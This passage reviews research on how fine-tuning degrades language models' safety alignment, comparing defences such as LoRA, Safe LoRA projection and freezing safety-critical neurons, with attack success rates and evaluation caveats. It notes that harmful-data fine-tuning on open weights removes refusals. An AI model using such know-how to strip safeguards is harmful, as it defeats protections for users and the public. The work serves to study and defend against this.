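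Some of this protection is possible without limiting the rank. Guo and colleagues tried adaptive sharpness-aware minimization (ASAM), which lets every weight change. At each step, it finds a nearby setting of the weights where the loss is higher and uses the gradient from there, which steers training toward flat regions of the loss. On the same Qwen version, ASAM held ASR to 18.7% after 100 examples, but ASR reached 52.1% after 5,000.

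Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, found that LoRA was worse for safety than full-parameter training. After they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the Dolly instructions, the model gave highly harmful answers to 18.8% of harmful requests with full-parameter training and 27.2% with LoRA. Hsu and colleagues also found a high ASR after LoRA training on the same model, so it is hard to treat LoRA as protective in general. The model, the data and the settings all seem to matter.

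### Pulling an update back toward the aligned model

LoRA limits how many directions an update can use, but not which ones. Safe LoRA, the method that Hsu and colleagues propose, tries to choose safer directions. It starts from the difference between an aligned and an unaligned version of the same model:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

For many open-weight models, these can be the published chat and base versions. The developer then trains with LoRA as usual. For each layer's update Δ, Safe LoRA computes PΔ, the part that lies along the output directions that V uses, where

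P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

The method measures the cosine between Δ and its projection PΔ. If the cosine is below a chosen threshold, the method replaces Δ with PΔ. Otherwise, it leaves Δ unchanged. Suppose V uses only the first of two directions and the threshold is 0.35. An update of (3, 4) has the projection (3, 0) and a cosine of 0.6, so it stays unchanged. An update of (1, 4) has a cosine of 0.24, so it becomes (1, 0). The method requires no further training or data.

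After the Alpaca training, Safe LoRA lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR from 86.7% to 6.7% and raised its score from 5.06 to 5.62 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored from 1 to 10. In another test of this model, the training data contained 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. Safe LoRA reduced ASR from 45.5% to below 9%, and the quality of the summaries changed by less than one point out of 100.

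It is less clear why the method works. If V is a square matrix that uses every direction, it has an inverse, and

V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ = VV⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹Vᵀ = I

so the projection leaves every update exactly as it was. The difference between two trained models often has close to full rank, as Mukherjee and colleagues found after reinforcement learning. In that case the exact formula should remove almost nothing, yet Hsu and colleagues report that it worked nearly as well as their standard version. Perhaps V lacked some directions in these models, or rounding errors affected the inverse.

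The standard version uses a quicker formula, VVᵀ/‖V‖, which isn't a true projection because it also changes the size of the update. If one direction accounts for a share p of V's squared size, the formula multiplies the part of the update along it by

p‖V‖

If ‖V‖ is 4, a direction with a 1% share keeps only 4% of its part of the update, whereas a true projection would keep all of it. A large matrix has thousands of directions, so most have shares far below 1%. Safe LoRA may therefore work mainly by removing most of the update in the layers it selects.

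One of its best results fits this explanation. When the training data was entirely harmful, Hsu and colleagues applied the formula to every adapted layer. The resulting model had an ASR of 3.03% and an MT-Bench score of 6.34, compared with 3.03% and 6.31 for the original model. A model that had lost its update would score about the same. For the dialogue summaries, they changed only about 11% of the adapted layers, so most of the new skill could survive, and changing more layers made the summaries worse. A useful control would set the update to zero in the same layers. If that worked as well, the directions in V would matter only for choosing the layers.

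Directions in V also may not be especially safe. Ponkshe and colleagues found that keeping the part of a harmful update along the main alignment directions usually preserved more of its harm than keeping a random part of the same size.

### Judging safety against the skill gained

A defence that blocks most of an update will preserve safety, but it may also block what the company wanted the model to learn. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should choose their training settings by performance on a real task and then compare safety. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, by Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), analyses this trade-off theoretically and relates its limits to factors such as how similar the safety data and task data are.

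Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with LoRA on tasks with checkable answers. They tried four combinations of rank and layers, saved a version after each of five passes through the data, and applied Safe LoRA as an alternative. They then gave the models 1,840 harmful requests and used Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify unsafe content, to judge the answers.

The table shows results for grade-school mathematics and science questions. Each cell gives accuracy on the task, then the percentage of harmful answers. The LoRA column shows the most accurate version. The last two columns show the most accurate and the least harmful Safe LoRA versions.

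| Task and model | Before | LoRA | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, least harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama 1B | 9.7 / 9.4 | 35.8 / 11.2 | 32.7 / 7.2 | 31.1 / 5.7 |
| Mathematics, Llama 8B | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 49.7 / 2.5 |
| Mathematics, Qwen 4B | 57.7 / 27.0 | 72.8 / 8.5 | 79.1 / 6.9 | 78.1 / 6.6 |
| Mathematics, Qwen 8B | 44.4 / 6.8 | 76.8 / 7.0 | 81.6 / 5.9 | 71.0 / 5.1 |
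| Science, Llama 1B | 26.1 / 9.4 | 55.4 / 10.8 | 47.4 / 8.3 | 46.3 / 6.0 |
| Science, Llama 8B | 48.1 / 5.1 | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 | 67.7 / 3.3 |
| Science, Qwen 4B | 29.5 / 27.0 | 75.3 / 14.2 | 76.8 / 8.3 | 76.8 / 8.3 |
| Science, Qwen 8B | 23.7 / 6.8 | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 |

Results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama show that a safety score can be misleading by itself. After the mathematics training, the least harmful Safe LoRA version gave harmful answers to only 2.5% of requests, but its accuracy had risen by less than 4 points, compared with more than 22 for ordinary LoRA. Much of its apparent protection could come from learning so little. The most accurate Safe LoRA version kept 97% of ordinary LoRA's gain and gave fewer than half as many harmful answers as ordinary LoRA, so learning less can't explain that reduction.

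The least harmful Safe LoRA versions also have an unfair advantage, because the researchers picked them for their safety scores but picked the LoRA versions for accuracy. In a fairer comparison, between the most accurate version of each, Safe LoRA was better at both safety and accuracy in three of the eight cases, worse at both in two, and safer but less accurate in the other three. Safe LoRA can help, but a company couldn't count on it without testing its own model.

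Safety also didn't always fall as the models learned more. On the tasks with checkable answers, the models generally became more harmful during the first one or two passes through the training data, then partly or fully recovered while their accuracy kept rising. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why. If a researcher stops one method early and another late, the difference in safety may only reflect when each was stopped.

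They also found a problem with automatic judges. After training on multiple-choice science questions, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model often answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard judged many of these meaningless answers unsafe, and the model's measured harmfulness rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. With Safe LoRA, measured harmfulness was 5.8% and accuracy was almost the same, but part of that improvement probably came from the model writing sentences again.

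The results also depended on the set of harmful requests used in the test. After mathematics training, the larger Llama model looked safer than the original on one set and less safe on another.

### Settings and chance

The settings of a training run can matter as much as the method. Guo and colleagues cite Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-Tuning*, for the view that aggressive optimization settings do much to destabilize safety. Similarly, Hsu and colleagues found that LoRA training on Alpaca raised the ASR of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by only about 3% at a learning rate suited to the task. A higher rate removed more of the model's safety but also made it much less useful. A defence tested only at a high learning rate may therefore be preventing damage that a careful developer would not cause.

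Even with identical settings, safety scores vary by chance. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca or Dolly with LoRA, repeating each run with five random seeds. Both models became substantially more harmful with either dataset. In the most extreme case, Llama complied with 73% of harmful requests under one seed and 82% under another. Scores also changed when they tested the same model again, because a model samples its words at random unless the tester turns this off.

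Differences of that size can't explain the 73-point gap between LoRA and full-parameter training on Llama after 100 examples. They matter more when the gap is only a few points, as it is in several comparisons between LoRA and Safe LoRA. Scores near 5% usually vary less than scores near 80%, but repeated runs would show how much of these small gaps is real.

Fraser and colleagues also had Llama answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions itself, then trained it on its own answers. Harmfulness rose far less than when they used the same LoRA method to train it on the original answers. So the damage depends heavily on how much new behaviour the data teaches. This makes it more plausible that some defences look good because the model learned less.

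### Why did freezing work in one study and fail in another?

A developer can freeze the parts of the model that matter most for safety, rather than limit the rank of later training. Wei and colleagues found that this barely helped when Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on 50 or 100 Alpaca examples, but Li and Kim found that it did help on the same model.

Li and Kim looked for whole neurons and input channels, each of which is an entire row or column of weights. They scored each unit by how much its activation varies across a set of prompts, multiplied by the squared size of the weights it feeds into:

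I = variance of activation × ‖outgoing weights‖²

A unit that hardly varies, or that feeds into very small weights, gets a low score. Li and Kim computed one score with harmful requests and another with ordinary tasks, and called a unit exclusive to safety if its safety score was much higher than its ordinary one. Only 1.3% of the units in Llama-2-7B-Chat met this test. Removing them raised ASR without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) from 18% to 84%, but lowered average accuracy only from 58.3% to 56.9%. About 71% of the units served both safety and ordinary abilities.

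They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or Dolly with some units frozen. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received highly harmful answers.

| Model and later data | Before (%) | Nothing frozen (%) | Safety units and 6% of shared units frozen (%) | Safety units and all shared units frozen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 0.3 | 18.8 | 10.6 | 9.0 |
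| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 3.0 | 23.0 | 19.4 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 3.0 | 37.2 | 28.2 | 23.6 |

On Llama-2, freezing about 7% of the units prevented roughly half of the damage. It helped much less on Llama-3, where Li and Kim also froze the first 12 layers to save computation. The best results came from freezing all the shared units as well, which meant freezing about 72% of Llama-2.

Li and Kim trained the frozen models for twice as many passes as the unfrozen ones, until their training loss was as low or lower, so less learning is not an obvious explanation. This is a strength of the study, though a low training loss doesn't guarantee equal skill on new questions. The models under the lighter restriction also had some help from a first pass of training with all the shared units frozen.

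Li and Kim may disagree with Wei and colleagues partly because the two groups froze different units. Wei and colleagues froze individual weights, so training could still change a neuron's output through its other weights. Li and Kim froze whole neurons, which prevents this, although changes in earlier layers can still alter a neuron's inputs.

The severity of the fine-tuning probably matters more. Wei and colleagues and Li and Kim both fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca data, tested it with plain harmful requests from AdvBench, and scored the answers by keywords. With nothing frozen, ASR reached 94% after 100 examples in Wei and colleagues' study, but only 5.3% in Li and Kim's. Since the model and data source were the same, the training settings must have differed greatly in how much damage they did. Freezing also helped somewhat in Wei and colleagues' mildest test. The two studies' results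 are compatible if freezing slows the loss of safety but strong enough training overcomes this effect.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to freeze each kind of unit separately in the same model, under both mild and severe training. They should also freeze an equally large random set of units, to show whether it matters that the frozen units are linked to safety.

### What a fair comparison must hold equal

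Comparing methods after the same number of examples or steps can make one look safer only because it learns more slowly. Suppose full-parameter training reaches 60% accuracy on a new task after 20 steps, with an ASR of 15%. After 200 steps, its accuracy is 62% and its ASR is 60%. LoRA needs 200 steps to reach 60% accuracy, also with an ASR of 15%. LoRA's ASR is 45 points lower when the methods are compared at 200 steps, but the same when they are compared at 60% accuracy.

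A fair test would therefore start each method from the same safe model, use the same data and compare safety at the same level of skill on the new task. Each method should have its own best learning rate and number of steps, since a rate that suits LoRA may ruin a model when every weight can change. Researchers should also choose the final version of each model by the same rule, repeat the runs with several seeds, and check that the models' answers are still coherent before a judge scores them. Because safety can fall and then recover, they would ideally plot ASR against accuracy throughout training instead of reporting one point.

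A comparison meant to advise developers should match the skill learned, not the distance the weights move. If a model learns the same skill through LoRA with a smaller change to its weights, and its safety survives as a result, developers benefit. Matching the distance addresses the more theoretical question of whether low rank protects safety in some way beyond keeping the change small. The comparison by Guo and colleagues matches neither skill nor distance, although the Qwen results suggest that its conclusion might hold in a fairer test.

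### Who has to apply the restriction?

All these defences work only if the person fine-tuning the model applies them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train every weight, leave the safety units unfrozen and skip the Safe LoRA step. Even LoRA fine-tuning can remove most refusals if the data is harmful. These methods help companies that want to keep a model safe but do little against people who want it unsafe. Lee and colleagues found much the same when they froze layers.

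A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can impose a restriction on every customer. It has both the aligned and unaligned weights, so it could apply Safe LoRA to each update before making the new model available. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly through OpenAI's service in 2025, the model became less harmful, whereas their open-weight models had become more harmful. They think OpenAI had added safeguards to the service, but they could not tell what these were or whether any restricted the weights.
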